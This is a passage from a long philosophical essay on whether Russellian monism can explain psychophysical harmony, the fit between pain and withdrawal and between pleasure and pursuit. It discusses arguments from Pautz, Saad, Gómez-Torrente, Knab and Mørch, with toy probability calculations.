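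Qualia Computing's *What Makes Tinnitus, Depression, and the Sound of the Bay Area* describes "Valence Structuralism", according to which how good or bad an experience feels depends on its structure. On one version, symmetry makes experiences pleasant, which might explain why dissonant noise is so unpleasant. Symmetry and its absence are structurally different, so making pleasant experiences unpleasant and vice versa would change their structure. This hypothesis is speculative. Even if it is true, we can ask why the brain states that make people seek more of something come with symmetrical experiences, since a creature that pursued dissonance and fled from harmony seems conceivable.

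### One set of quiddities for every feeling

If one quiddity fills each basic role, the same few quiddities occur in the brain of someone in pain, the brain of someone enjoying a peach, and a rock. Pautz relies on this uniformity in his worry about waking and sleeping brains. It also has consequences for the lottery, though he doesn't apply it there.

Let *q* be the assignment of quiddities, *a* the arrangement of matter in someone's brain, and *f* the principles by which quiddities combine, so that the person's experience is *f*(*q*, *a*). Within our world *q* never varies, so it is the same when a cook burns her hand as when she then eats a peach. Quiddities may help make up both her pain and her pleasure, but the difference between them must come from the change in *a*.

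This limits how many patterns of feeling are possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten kinds of brain state, some leading to pursuit and some to withdrawal, and that each comes with either a pleasant or an unpleasant feeling. A dualist can imagine changing the psychophysical laws one at a time, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. In the earlier toy example, the Russellian monist had thirty assignments of quiddities. Each assignment fixes the feelings in all ten states at once, so at most thirty of the 1,024 patterns are possible. If there are infinitely many candidate quiddities, as Pautz supposes, this limit may disappear.

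But having fewer possibilities doesn't make harmony more likely. Only one of the 1,024 patterns pairs pleasant feelings with pursuit and unpleasant feelings with withdrawal in all ten states, and nothing in the example guarantees that any of the thirty assignments yields it. Suppose each assignment were equally likely to yield any of the patterns, independently of the others. The chance that ours yields the harmonious one would then be 1 in 1,024, the same as for a dualist who thinks every set of laws is equally likely. The chance that at least one of the thirty does would be about 3 per cent.

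These equal chances are an assumption, and the true *f* may make far more assignments harmonious. Perhaps all thirty are, in which case it doesn't matter which one we have. But then we would want to know why quiddities combine so favourably. Uniformity therefore reduces the luck in which quiddities we have, but moves much of it into the principles of combination. Even if these principles are necessary, their necessity wouldn't explain the pattern, just as necessity doesn't explain the pattern in the sums of odd numbers.

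### The palette problem

Much therefore depends on how quiddities combine, and two parts of the combination problem bear on this. One is the palette problem, the worry that a handful of quiddities could not yield the whole range of human experience. McGinn, in *An Argument Against Panpsychism*, thinks this looks impossible if particles have only three or four mental properties. He considers the reply that physical objects also vary greatly, although their particles have few properties. But chairs and clouds differ mainly in how their parts fit together. The reply works only if the smell of coffee and the look of a blue sky differ in the same way, and they don't seem to.

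Chalmers divides the possible solutions into small-palette and large-palette ones. On a small-palette solution, a few basic qualities blend into all the rest. For example, someone aware of some redness and some whiteness in the same place is plausibly aware of pink. Luke Roelofs argues in *Phenomenal Blending and the Palette Problem* (2014) that panpsychists can meet the challenge along these lines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism*, he thinks we can't recognise or even imagine the basic ingredients because we only ever experience them in extremely complex mixtures. If so, our failure to imagine how a few ingredients could be enough is poor evidence that they aren't. This is a fair answer to the charge that a small palette couldn't be enough, but it doesn't explain how the blending works. Chalmers adds that we seem able to conceive of the ingredients, and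 of everything physical that happens to them, without the blend.

On a large-palette solution, all the qualities of human experience exist at the fundamental level. Patrick Lewtas posits a basic experiential property for every basic quality that people experience. *Color may be the phenomenal dual aspect of two-state quantum systems* describes solutions on which every type of quality has existed since the universe began, and brains produce experiences by sampling from this stock. The qualities don't need to blend, but there are far more of them than basic physical roles. If each role has only one quiddity, most qualities fill no role and so have no effects. Chalmers notes that one could let many quiddities share a role, but one would then have to suppose that something much more complicated underlies the simple laws of physics.

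A small palette limits the lottery by keeping the quiddities uniform, so the difference between pain and pleasure depends on how they are arranged and blended. A large palette could explain pain by the presence of painful quiddities, but different quiddities would then fill the same role in different places, making the lottery much larger. If any of six quiddities could fill a single role in each of ten kinds of brain state, there would be 6¹⁰ possible assignments, or more than 60 million. It would also be remarkable for painful quiddities to be concentrated in the states that make people withdraw, since they have the same causal effects as pleasant ones.

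### The structural mismatch problem

The other difficulty concerns the structure of experience, and Chalmers considers it one of the more powerful objections to Russellian monism. If quiddities share the structure of the properties whose roles they fill, together they should yield something structured like the brain. But the experience of a smooth red patch in the middle of a visual field doesn't resemble a mass of separate firing cells. Daniel Stoljar replies that the layout belongs to what the experience represents and not to the experience itself. Chalmers answers that experiences still resemble and differ from one another in the same ways as the things they represent, so at least some of the structure belongs to the experiences themselves.

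A brain has many structures, so anyone who says that structure fixes the character of experience faces the difficulty of saying which one does. Chalmers thinks the best option is that experience follows the structure of the information in the brain. For example, the visual system carries information about a coin's shape and position, and the experience of seeing the coin has a matching layout.

That would help considerably with luck. The same information guides the hand towards the coin, so a single principle would account for many matches between what people see and what they do. It would help less with pain, because a brain state that carries the information "damage here, withdraw" could conceivably come with a pleasant feeling that varied with the place and severity of the damage. That feeling would preserve all the information but have the wrong valence.

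Russellian monists also have to say why quiddities combine in this way. In physics, information is a derivative and somewhat arbitrary feature of the brain, and one would expect quiddities to follow more basic features. Chalmers says that one could write down laws linking information to experience, but that it is hard to see how these laws could be necessary rather than brute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar objection to Russellian monists who hold that quiddities merely cause experiences, which is that they need causal laws just like those of dualists who believe that mind and body interact.

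One recent attempt to ease the mismatch, *Structure & Quality* (2025), models Russellian monism as a network, with points for neutral entities and arrows for one entity's effect on another. Sorting the arrows by where they start shows the physical structure, and sorting them by where they end shows the mental structure. For example, if arrows run from *a* to *b*, from *a* to *c* and from *b* to *c*, the first sorting groups the two arrows that leave *a*, and the second groups the two that reach *c*. So one network can have two structures that look quite different. But both sortings depend only on the arrows. If the sortings settled everything about experience, replacing the points with others would make no difference to what anyone felt.

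Another approach appeals to quantum physics. *Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe* (2025) argues that the combination problem is most acute in classical physics, where the properties of the parts determine every property of the whole. Entangled particles have a joint state that their separate states don't determine, so a whole might have an experience that isn't built up from smaller ones. *Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism* (2025) extends this approach to persons. Chalmers had earlier doubted that brains sustain the stable, large-scale entanglement this would require, and pointed out that a brain's quantum state doesn't have the structure of a visual field either. Entanglement alone also wouldn't explain why a brain's joint state during withdrawal should be painful.

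Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to the way the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. *Integrated information theory* (2026) describes a universe that, on this theory, consists mostly of tiny scraps of experience, or "ontological dust", with rich experience only where matter is arranged in a very complex way. Arrangement then explains almost all the differences in experience, as one would expect if quiddities were uniform. But Chalmers suggests reading Tononi's principle as a fundamental law of nature, in which case the fit between experience and behaviour depends on what the law happens to be.

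*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports that nobody has yet explained how simple experiences compose complex ones. Without that explanation, nobody can work out *f* for even one assignment of quiddities, or say whether burns would be painful under nearly all assignments or hardly any.

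## Whether the match needs an explanation

A Russellian monist can grant that other quiddities would have given us mismatched experiences and still reject step 6 of the lottery argument, the claim that our harmonious assignment needs an explanation. Explanations have to stop somewhere. Cosmologists explain the present state of the universe by its earlier states and the laws, and if they ever trace it back to the initial conditions, they may have to accept those without explanation. The monist can say that the assignment of quiddities is a brute fact of the same sort.

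Pautz answers that this adds another kind of brute fact to those everybody accepts, because the theory has an extra "moving part" on which the character of experience depends. He is right that it is another kind of fact, but that doesn't mean it needs explaining.

The comparison with initial conditions doesn't help the monist much either. Some philosophers think the initial conditions of our universe need an explanation, because slightly different ones would have ruled out life. So we need to know what makes a fact need an explanation.

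### Monkeys, pebbles and coins

*Calling for Explanation* (2020) describes two extreme positions and one in between. At one extreme, every fact must have an explanation, so the quiddities need one whether or not they yield harmony. At the other, no fact calls for explanation just because of what it is like, and we can find out which facts are brute only by investigating. In between, some facts call for explanation and others don't.

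Pautz needs the intermediate position, on which a fact calls for explanation if we have reason to believe it has one even before we find it. Feeling surprised by the fact isn't enough. If a fact does call for explanation, we have some reason to reject a theory that makes it inexplicable, though other considerations can outweigh that reason. Russellian monism doesn't in itself make harmony inexplicable. Only the reply that harmony is a brute fact does, so if harmony calls for explanation, a monist could still hope to find one.

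The usual argument for the intermediate position uses the example of a monkey at a keyboard. If the monkey types "My name is Curious George", everyone looks for an explanation, but nobody does if it types a string of gibberish. Both exact strings are extremely improbable, perhaps equally so, so improbability alone can't explain the difference.

The philosopher Roger White proposed an answer in 2007, in a paper on the origin of life. Knab, in *Origins of Life Research Does Not Rest on a Mistake*, states it as a theorem of probability. Let C be the hypothesis that something happened by chance and E what we observe. Then

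> P(C | E) < P(C) if and only if P(E | not-C) > P(E | C).

An observation counts against chance only if it is more likely on the alternatives to chance than on chance. Suppose the monkey has 27 keys, for the letters and the space. The sentence about George takes 25 keystrokes, so the probability of getting it by random typing is about 1 in 6 × 10³⁵. Now suppose there is one chance in a million that a prankster rigged the keyboard, and one in a million that a prankster would choose this sentence. The probability that a prankster rigged the keyboard to produce it is then one in a trillion, which is vastly greater than the probability of getting it by random typing. A prankster would have no special reason to choose the gibberish, so seeing it gives us no reason to suspect one.

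White also imagines pebbles on a beach. If they lie in order of size, some physical process probably sorted them. If they form a smiling stick figure, someone probably arranged them. If they lie scattered about, neither a sorting process nor an arranger would make that particular scatter more likely than chance would. White concludes that life's value is not evidence against life having arisen by chance, unless we suspect that someone intended it. An agent might favour valuable outcomes, but White sees no reason why blind laws would make them more likely.

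If he is right, a Russellian monist who rules out a designer could treat harmony as a lucky coincidence. Mørch, in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, shares his doubt that good fortune alone needs an explanation. Someone who wins the lottery ten times in a row has probably cheated, because cheats try to win. But if we rule out cheating, and no mechanical process would favour those numbers, we can reasonably conclude that the winner was lucky.

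Mørch nonetheless thinks that the link between pain and harm, and between pleasure and benefit, calls for explanation. If the match were due to chance, the reverse would have been just as probable. There are also intermediate cases, such as pain going with neutral stimuli and pleasure with harmful ones, so the alternatives together have a probability above 0.5. Mørch admits that the match is far less improbable than physicists take a life-permitting universe to be. A coin has only a one-half chance of landing heads, and nobody looks for an explanation when it does. Mørch's argument has force because there is a rival hypothesis that needs no designer, namely that pain and pleasure have their effects by their own nature.

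Knab argues that we can have evidence against chance even without a rival of this kind. Suppose we shake up 1,000 paper bags of the molecules common on the early Earth, and 90 per cent of them then contain self-replicating molecules. It would be unreasonable to attribute this to chance, even if we had no idea why physical laws should favour self-replicators. Knab explains how this is consistent with White's theorem by imagining a coin that formed naturally in a crack in the Earth's crust. We have no idea whether it is weighted towards heads or tails, so we spread our confidence evenly over every possible probability of heads, *w*, from 0 to 1. A fair coin lands heads twice running with probability 1/4. For the natural coin, the probability is the average of *w*², which is 1/3. So two heads are evidence that the coin isn't fair, though we had no reason to expect a bias towards heads.

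This bears on harmony, which consists of many matches. In the earlier example, each of ten kinds of brain state came with either a pleasant or an unpleasant feeling. If heads stands for a feeling that fits, ten matches correspond to ten heads in a row. That run has a probability of 1/1,024 with a fair coin and 1/11 with the natural one, so it is about 93 times more likely with the natural coin. By the same reasoning, ten matches are evidence that some common principle explains them, even if we can't say what it is. Russellian monists might suggest that the principle lies in how quiddities combine.

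But ten tails would also have a probability of 1/11 with the natural coin. That result corresponds to a world where every pleasure accompanies avoidance and every pain accompanies pursuit. Knab's reasoning therefore supports the existence of a common principle but gives no reason to expect it to produce harmony rather than complete inversion.

*Calling for Explanation* defends a different criterion, taken from George Schlesinger, on which a fact calls for explanation if it belongs to a relevant type that was very unlikely to have any instances. For example, a die that lands 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 over and over gives an orderly sequence, and few possible sequences are orderly. To judge what was likely, we have to set aside our knowledge of the actual outcome, but we don't need a rival hypothesis. In the toy example of thirty assignments, this criterion makes the harmonious assignment special because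 it is the only one of its type, and the other twenty-nine are all disharmonious.

It is difficult to say which types are relevant, since every assignment belongs to some rare type. Being orderly is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a type relevant. A stone that flew about at random after someone threw it would surely call for explanation, and a world with pain and pleasure swapped would be just as orderly as ours. Pautz can say that harmony is a relevant type because we can describe it by what people have reason to do, without knowing which quiddities there are. This is plausible, but White's criterion is better supported, since it follows from the rules of probability. On that criterion, step 6 amounts to the claim that harmony is evidence against a brute assignment if some hypothesis with a reasonable chance of being true makes harmony more likely.

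### Probability without a measure

All of this assumes that we can say how likely harmony was by chance, which isn't clear if there are infinitely many possible assignments. Suppose we could list them as the first, the second, the third and so on. They couldn't all have the same probability, because the probabilities must add up to 1. If each had the same probability above zero, the total would exceed 1, and if each had probability zero, the usual way of adding probabilities would give a total of zero.

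The problem remains if the candidates form a continuous range. Suppose one quality could fill the role of charge at any intensity from 0 to 1, and experiences fit only if the intensity is below 0.1. If we spread our confidence evenly over intensities, the probability of harmony is 10 per cent. Someone who measures the same quality by the square of its intensity, and spreads her confidence evenly over that, gets 1 per cent, since the square of 0.1 is 0.01. The quality itself gives us no reason to prefer either scale. Knab's calculation depends on a similar choice about weightings, and he remarks in a footnote that we set aside this problem, known as Bertrand's paradox, "at our peril".

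People who argue that the constants of physics are finely tuned for life face the same difficulty. *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence* acknowledges a controversy over how to get probabilities from the range of values a constant might have, but follows physicists, who are comfortable doing so. Russellian monists have no such practice to follow. Constants have numerical values, but nobody knows how to place quiddities on a scale.

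We can't show that psychophysical harmony is rare by counting possible worlds. In *Consciousness, psychophysical harmony, and anthropic reasoning*, Gómez-Torrente (2023) points out that among all possible worlds, whatever their physics, there are presumably as many harmonious worlds as disharmonious ones. Both sets have the same infinite size, because we can vary a world endlessly in parts that have nothing to do with its conscious inhabitants. Harmony is then neither rare nor typical. He thinks it is rare among worlds with our physical history, which are the only worlds that arguments about luck usually consider. But even then, the sizes of infinite sets don't settle proportions. For example, there are as many multiples of a million as there are whole numbers, though we would ordinarily call the multiples rare.

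A comparative argument can avoid some of these problems. Evidence supports one hypothesis over another only if the first makes it likelier. In *Psychophysical Harmony*, Cutter and Crummett note that the exact arrangement of the stars is very unlikely if there is no God, but equally unlikely if there is one, so it isn't evidence for God. Suppose a rival hypothesis starts out a twentieth as probable as a brute assignment, but makes harmony a hundred times likelier. After we take harmony into account, the rival is five times as probable. We don't need to know how likely harmony was on either hypothesis, only the ratio between the two likelihoods.

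We still need some reason to think that harmony is less likely on a brute assignment. Here too a comparison may be enough. Instead of measuring the assignments, we can sort them by the experiences they would give us. Suppose that harmony is no likelier than any of *n* other outcomes, and that only one of these outcomes can occur. The probabilities of all *n* + 1 outcomes can't add up to more than 1, so

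> P(harmony) ≤ 1 / (*n* + 1).

If the other outcomes are uniform darkness, a lukewarm sensation and an exchange of tastes, harmony has a probability of at most 1/4. If they are the 1,023 mismatched patterns of feeling in the ten-state example, the probability is at most 1/1,024. These limits hold even if infinitely many assignments lead to each outcome.

The argument requires us to judge that harmony is no more likely than any of the alternatives. A monist could reject that judgement if she had an account of how quiddities combine that made harmony more likely, but nobody has one. She could also say that we know too little about quiddities to compare the likelihoods. That position is consistent and blocks the argument, but if she takes it, she can't claim that Russellian monism gives us any reason to expect harmony.

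### Saad's argument from other minds in nature

Another way to deal with harmony is to make it seem less remarkable, and in 2022 Bradford Saad argued that panpsychists can do this. He uses "panpsychism" for the view that conscious subjects are everywhere in nature, so most of them are not living things. On the rival "biological view", most conscious physical subjects are living things. Neither view settles what consciousness consists in, so a Russellian monist could hold either. The panpsychist version of Russellian monism fits Saad's panpsychism if particles have experiences, while the panprotopsychist version doesn't require any experience outside living things.

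His argument has four premises.

1. Many types of experience regularly precede responses for which they give reasons.
2. This pattern calls for explanation.
3. If it does, it supports views that can deal with that demand better over views that deal with it worse.
4. Panpsychism can deal with it better than the biological view.

So harmony supports panpsychism over the biological view. Saad doesn't claim that panpsychism is therefore probable, since that depends on the other arguments for and against it.

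To defend the fourth premise, Saad sets two conditions on a satisfactory explanation. It must reduce the demand for explanation, so it can't rely on facts that need explaining about as much as harmony does. It must also be stable, meaning that if it is correct, harmony could not easily have failed to occur. White defended stability as an explanatory virtue in *Explanation as a Guide to Induction* (2005). Saad thinks it isn't enough to say that harmony exists because experiences cause the responses they give reasons for. That may be true, but we would then want to know why the causal powers of experiences match the reasons they give.

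These conditions also help sort the Russellian monist's options. Suppose she explains harmony by which quiddities actually fill which roles and the principles by which quiddities combine. We can then ask, just as urgently, why this assignment and these principles suit each other. The explanation is also unstable if other quiddities could easily have filled the roles. Making the assignment necessary would secure stability, but it would be just as urgent to explain why the assignment suits the principles.

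Saad also allows a second kind of satisfactory response, which reduces the need for an explanation without providing one. Suppose Winslow's lottery ticket matches the winning number. This looks suspicious if he bought the only ticket. If you learn that a great many people bought tickets, you may still not know why Winslow won, but you will be less inclined to look for a special explanation.

Saad argues that panpsychists can say something similar. The only harmony we know of occurs in living things. Nothing in our theories of electrons and rocks suggests that their experiences, if they have any, give them reasons for what they do. Positing harmony there too would give us more to explain. If non-living subjects have most of the types of experience that exist, then the harmonious types are exceptions in a large and varied collection.

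Someone who holds the biological view can't copy this response by supposing that most human experiences don't fit behaviour. We attribute experiences to other people by assuming that their experiences fit what they do, so without this assumption we would have no idea what anyone else feels. Saad also argues that someone who holds the biological view can't satisfactorily explain the match by appealing to functionalism, a designer, or laws that direct experiences to cause rational responses.

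### The lottery winner's mistake

A well-known objection to reasoning of this kind is that it violates the requirement to use all of one's relevant evidence. Suppose Winslow buys one ticket in a lottery with a million possible numbers, and wins. If his is the only ticket, the chance that somebody wins is one in a million. If people hold 900,000 different numbers, it is 90 per cent. But Winslow's evidence is that he won, and the chance of that was one in a million however many tickets other people bought. If he infers from his win that many people probably bought tickets, he is using only the vaguer fact that someone won.

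According to *Is Fine-Tuning Evidence for a Multiverse?*, this criticism began with Ian Hacking, who in 1987 accused defenders of John Wheeler's oscillating universe of an "inverse gambler's fallacy". White later extended the charge to multiverse theories in general. He argued that other universes may make it more likely that some universe permits life, but not that ours does. Similarly, unharmonious electrons may make harmony somewhere in nature less remarkable without making it more likely that human beings would have fitting experiences.

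Saad replies that Winslow knows how lotteries work, so he knows that his chance of winning didn't depend on how many other people played. We have no comparable knowledge of how we came by our evidence of harmony, so we can't say that it is independent of panpsychism. Saad adds that nobody reasons from all of their evidence at once, and that using only part of it is acceptable unless what we leave out undercuts the support that part gives. So the critic has to say which detail of the harmony we observe undercuts its support for panpsychism, and Saad considers three candidates.

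One argument for the biological view over panpsychism is that panpsychism doesn't explain why the harmony we observe occurs in living things. Saad doubts that this is any more striking than harmony in molecules or galaxies would be. Besides, a view can explain harmony without explaining where it occurs, just as a suspect's motive can explain why he committed a crime without explaining his choice of weapon. A second argument is that the biological view leads us to expect harmony in organisms if it occurs at all. Saad answers that we already knew that organisms have many types of experience, and that crediting the biological view for this again would count the same evidence twice. A third argument is that the harmonious experiences are our own. But once we take it as given that we are conscious organisms, both views imply the same distribution of harmony among creatures like us, so this fact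 doesn't favour either.

These replies may clear Saad of Winslow's mistake, but they don't answer Pautz's question of why we have a harmonious assignment of quiddities. If one quiddity fills each role everywhere, electrons have the same quiddities as the parts of our brains. Pautz's lottery has only one draw for each world, so the electrons' experiences are further results of the same assignment and don't explain why we have it.

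If quiddities combined haphazardly within our world, some arrangements of matter would have fitting experiences and most would not. With enough kinds of matter, this variation would explain why there is some harmony somewhere, but not why it is concentrated in the brains of animals. Suppose again that there are ten kinds of brain state, and that each has an even chance of coming with a fitting feeling. The probability that all ten do is 1/1,024, and adding a million kinds of conscious rock would not change it.

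Saad's premise that non-living things have most of the types of experience is also doubtful on many versions of Russellian monism. On a small-palette version, fundamental entities have only a few simple types of experience and rocks have no experiences as wholes, so nearly all the variety is in animals' experiences, which mostly fit. There may be far more conscious electrons than conscious animals, but if electrons all have much the same experience, they add very few types. Saad's response works better for a panpsychist who thinks that molecules, stars and tables have rich experiences.

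### Other worlds and the people in them

A monist who needs variation among worlds could suppose that many of the other worlds are real. Gómez-Torrente proposes this on behalf of dualists, using anthropic reasoning, which starts from what must be true for anyone to ask the question. If there are countless universes with different physical constants, it is unsurprising that we observe one whose constants permit life, because nobody could be alive to observe any other kind.

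Gómez-Torrente calls psychophysical laws harmonious if they give people experiences that mostly represent their surroundings correctly and mostly help make sense of what people then do. His argument has two premises.

1. To an intellectually sophisticated conscious mind, its experiences must appear to give a fairly complete and accurate picture of the physical events that lead to them.
2. If the psychophysical laws of its world did not appear harmonious to such a mind, its experiences would not appear complete and accurate in this way.

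It follows that the laws must appear harmonious to any such mind. Gómez-Torrente defends the first premise by pointing out that people who thought their experiences sparse or unreliable couldn't take their own science and philosophy seriously. For the second, he argues that if someone's experiences appear complete and accurate to her, both parts of harmony will appear to be present. The laws must appear to give her correct experiences, and her actions must appear to make sense in light of her experiences. When she eats an apple, for example, her action makes sense in light of an experience of an apple, and since her experiences appear complete, she will take herself to have had one.

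The premises alone don't make it less surprising that sophisticated minds exist, so Gómez-Torrente needs many real worlds. If every possible world exists, as Lewis believed, or at least a large class of worlds with varied conscious lives, then some of them contain such minds, and only those minds will ask why their experiences fit. Lewis denied that anthropic reasoning explains anything, because he thought an explanation must give information about the causes or laws in our own world. Gómez-Torrente thinks there may be other kinds of explanation. By Saad's standards, the reasoning would only need to reduce the demand for an explanation.

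If we accept the many worlds, the argument removes some luck. In a world where people see only darkness, nobody's visual experience gives a complete picture of anything. But it isn't obvious that the first premise excludes these people. In his main version of the argument, Gómez-Torrente treats beliefs as physical states. People in the dark world have our brain states, so in that sense they believe that their experiences are rich and accurate, and they write the same papers about anthropic reasoning as we do. The premise excludes them only if "appear" refers to how things consciously seem. In Gómez-Torrente's second version, beliefs are themselves conscious, which would help, but then we need to know why conscious beliefs fit what people say and write.

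Creatures with pleasure and pain exchanged are a more serious problem for an anthropic explanation. Their experiences could give them as complete and accurate a picture of their surroundings as ours give us, and they could do physics and philosophy, but they would flee from pleasures and seek out agonies. Mørch makes the general point that anthropic reasoning doesn't apply here, because different pairings of feelings and stimuli would still leave living, conscious creatures to experience them. Pautz likewise says in a footnote that many universes and a selection effect can't really explain this kind of luck.

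Cutter and Crummett compare such creatures with Boltzmann brains, short-lived brains that form by chance out of disorder, with false memories. If a cosmological theory implies that most observers are Boltzmann brains, the large orderly world around us is evidence against that theory, because a typical observer would see much less order. Similarly, if different worlds have all sorts of psychophysical laws, most observers should find a good deal of mismatch, perhaps in taste or in one or two other senses, but we find much more harmony than an observer needs.

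Gómez-Torrente replies that an observer needs more than the minimally coherent conscious life that Cutter and Crummett require. It must take its experience to be fairly complete and reliable. This is a fair answer for gross failures of sight and hearing, but swapping pleasure and pain wouldn't make anyone's picture of the world less complete. Gómez-Torrente leaves this case out of his definition of harmony. He doubts that any feeling gives reasons for behaviour by its own nature, so he doesn't count the fit between pain and withdrawal as something to explain. For anyone who thinks that agony is bad in itself, his argument omits the most troubling part of the puzzle.

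If quiddities replace the dualist's laws, the anthropic argument needs real worlds that share our structure but differ in their quiddities. Gómez-Torrente suggests that if physicists are right about a multiverse, each physical universe might correspond to a whole class of universes with different conscious lives. For a dualist, the psychophysical laws would then vary as the physical constants do, while for a Russellian monist, different quiddities would fill the role of charge in different universes. No physical theory could give us evidence of that variation in quiddities, because the physics would be the same whichever quiddity filled the role. And if only our quiddities could fill the roles, then even if every possible world is real, none with our structure has different experiences, so there is no range of worlds for anthropic selection to act on.

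The monist may be better off than the dualist in one respect. A dualist's laws for sight and for pain can vary separately, so considering only worlds where people see accurately doesn't settle what they feel when they burn themselves. If quiddities are uniform, one kind of experience can't change unless a quiddity is replaced everywhere. Perhaps every assignment of quiddities that gives people accurate sight also makes burns painful, in which case the anthropic argument would explain fitting pain as well as accurate sight. But we can't tell whether this is so without knowing how quiddities combine, and if nearly every assignment makes burns painful, we wouldn't need the other worlds to explain why burns hurt.

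## Whether feelings produce their effects by their own nature

Most people would explain the match between pain and withdrawal by saying that we pull away from things because they hurt. William James turned this thought into an argument in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He noticed that burns, wounds, hunger, suffocation and work when exhausted feel bad, while eating and resting after fatigue feel good, and he thought natural selection could explain why. In a passage that Mørch quotes, he imagines an animal that enjoys suffocating, and says that if the pleasure made it keep its head under water, it would live for four or five minutes.

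This explanation requires feelings to affect what animals do. If feelings have no effects, a creature that enjoys burns will survive as well as one that hates them, provided both move away from fire. James therefore rejected epiphenomenalism.

Karl Popper later argued more bluntly that consciousness evolved and useless features don't evolve, so consciousness is not useless. But useless features do evolve, as by-products of useful ones, an objection C. D. Broad had anticipated and Frank Jackson made again. The redness of blood, for example, is probably a by-product of the haemoglobin that carries oxygen. James's version avoids Popper's mistake because he can allow that feelings might be by-products and still ask why we should then expect pain to accompany burns and not breathing.

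### What James took for granted

As Mørch reports, William Robinson in 2007 and Joseph Corabi in 2014 objected that pain has to cause avoidance in particular, not just have some effect. Suppose that pain made animals approach whatever caused it and pleasure made them flee. Natural selection would then favour creatures that found food painful and fire pleasant, because they would eat well and keep away from fire, even though their lives would be miserable.

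So a dualist who thinks experiences act on the body needs a law that pain causes avoidance, and a physicalist needs to identify pain with a brain state that causes avoidance. But an epiphenomenalist can likewise posit a law that brain states which cause avoidance produce pain. All three theories then predict the correlations James noticed, but each assumes something about as surprising as the correlations themselves.

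Physicalists might add that identities are necessary, but Corabi answers that this alone doesn't make the correlations less surprising. Mørch doesn't think Russellian monists do better unless they also say how a quiddity's feel bears on what it does.

### The phenomenal powers view

Mørch's remedy is the phenomenal powers view, which holds that pain, by feeling bad, necessarily makes people try to avoid it, and that pleasure, by feeling good, necessarily makes them try to prolong it. Timothy Sprigge and Harold Langsam defended similar views before her.

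Pain necessitates only an attempt to avoid it, a mental effort that may fail. Even this attempt follows only if nothing interferes. For example, someone cleaning a wound puts up with pain to prevent worse pain later. Mørch thinks masochists seek the pleasure or excitement that certain pains bring, since they avoid other pains as everyone else does.

Mørch thinks the feeling of pain is enough by itself to produce avoidance, which is an unusual claim about causation. Followers of David Hume think that effects merely follow their causes regularly, and David Armstrong thought that laws of nature tie causes to their effects from outside. On either theory, nothing in pain itself would stop it from leading to pursuit in a world with other regularities or other laws.

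If "pain" meant "whatever people try to avoid", the connection between pain and avoidance would be trivial, because it would hold by definition. Mørch therefore uses "pain" for a feeling that you identify by having it or remembering it, not by its effects.

Mørch's main argument, in *Does Dispositionalism Entail Panpsychism?*, is that if pain has a power by its own nature, we can't conceive of it having a different one. She grants that we may be able to conceive of pain that has no effects, or that leads to pursuit through mere regularity or an external law. But she finds it inconceivable that the pain of stepping on a nail could, just by how it feels, make you try to get more of it.

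Mørch assumes only that pain has some power by virtue of how it feels, without saying which. Her argument therefore doesn't rest on the trivial truth that whatever has a power has the power it has. If we make the same assumption about billiard balls, and think of them in terms of how they look, we can still conceive of one passing straight through another.

Mørch supports the claim with a story about Maya, who was born unable to feel pain and grew up so isolated that she never learned that people avoid it. After doctors cure her, she steps on a nail. Mørch thinks Maya would know at once that anyone who has this feeling will try to avoid it, provided she assumes that the feeling has its effects because of how it feels. *Phenomenal Powers*, a later paper still in draft, adds a variation in which Maya, who has a passion for studying experience, touches a live wire and endures the pain until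 the current stops. Although she never tries to get away, she can tell what the pain would have made her do if she had been less curious. She could not learn anything comparable by watching a billiard ball once.

This leaves open whether pain has any power at all. Mørch suggests that an ideal reasoner, with the full feeling of pain vividly in mind, would find even powerless pain inconceivable. Ordinary reasoners can't easily check this, because severe pain is too distracting. Her more modest argument is that we have a clear idea of how pain could have a power, and that there are independent reasons to believe in causal powers, such as that the regularity of nature would otherwise be a huge coincidence. This argument is easier to defend, but it gives a Russellian monist a weaker answer to the problem of psychophysical luck.

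### One principle in place of many laws

If pain makes animals avoid what causes it, James's explanation works. Animals that feel pain when they burn themselves survive, while those that feel pain when they eat don't. Mørch argues that this explanation is also more general than its rivals. A dualist needs one law for pain, another for pleasure and another for fear, and so assumes as many facts as she explains. Mørch has a single principle that mentions neither pain nor avoidance. Mørch also relies on facts about how each experience feels, but everyone is trying to explain those facts, so they don't count against her theory in particular.

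Mørch also values what she calls ultimacy. An explanation lacks it if we can ask the same question again about whatever does the explaining. If we explain avoidance by a law that links it with pain, we can ask why the opposite law doesn't hold. If people avoid pain because of how it feels, Mørch thinks that anyone who still asks why must have forgotten how pain feels, or must doubt that the feeling causes the avoidance. We can't go on to ask why pain feels the way it does, since a feeling of another kind would not be pain. We can still ask why nails cause pain and haircuts don't, but natural selection can answer that.

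In the later paper, Mørch leaves evolution out and argues directly from harmony. It seems that pain could have gone with pursuit, or with dancing, but it goes with avoidance. This was unlikely by chance and nearly certain if feelings act by virtue of how they feel, so it supports the phenomenal powers view. Mørch notes that this support would matter little if the view were very improbable to begin with. But the initial probability can be quite low. Suppose we were 99 per cent sure that the view was false, and then found that ten kinds of brain state all had fitting feelings. If the chance of this was 1 in 1,024 with the view false, the odds in favour of the view would rise from 1:99 to 1,024:99, or about 10:1.

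These numbers are invented and leave out other explanations of the match. They also rest on the assumption that the view predicts fitting feelings. Whether it does depends on whether Maya could make her prediction, or whether we only think she could because we already know what pain does.

### What happens to the lottery

Pautz's lottery relies on the contingency thesis, that other quiddities could have filled the roles that ours fill. Howell argued that, if so, what a quiddity feels like makes no difference to what it does. Mørch rejects that conclusion in *The Phenomenal Powers View and the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*. She combines the phenomenal powers view with the panpsychist version of Russellian monism, so that the feelings of particles explain the laws of physics. She says that if a pleasurelike quiddity replaced a painlike one, attraction would replace repulsion. The resulting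 world would not have our world's structure, so it could not be a mismatch world.

The toy example has two roles, six candidate quiddities and thirty assignments. Suppose that A and C can only do what mass does, that B and D can only do what charge does, and that E and F do something unknown to our physics. Then only 2 × 2 = 4 of the thirty assignments are possible: (A, B), (A, D), (C, B) and (C, D).

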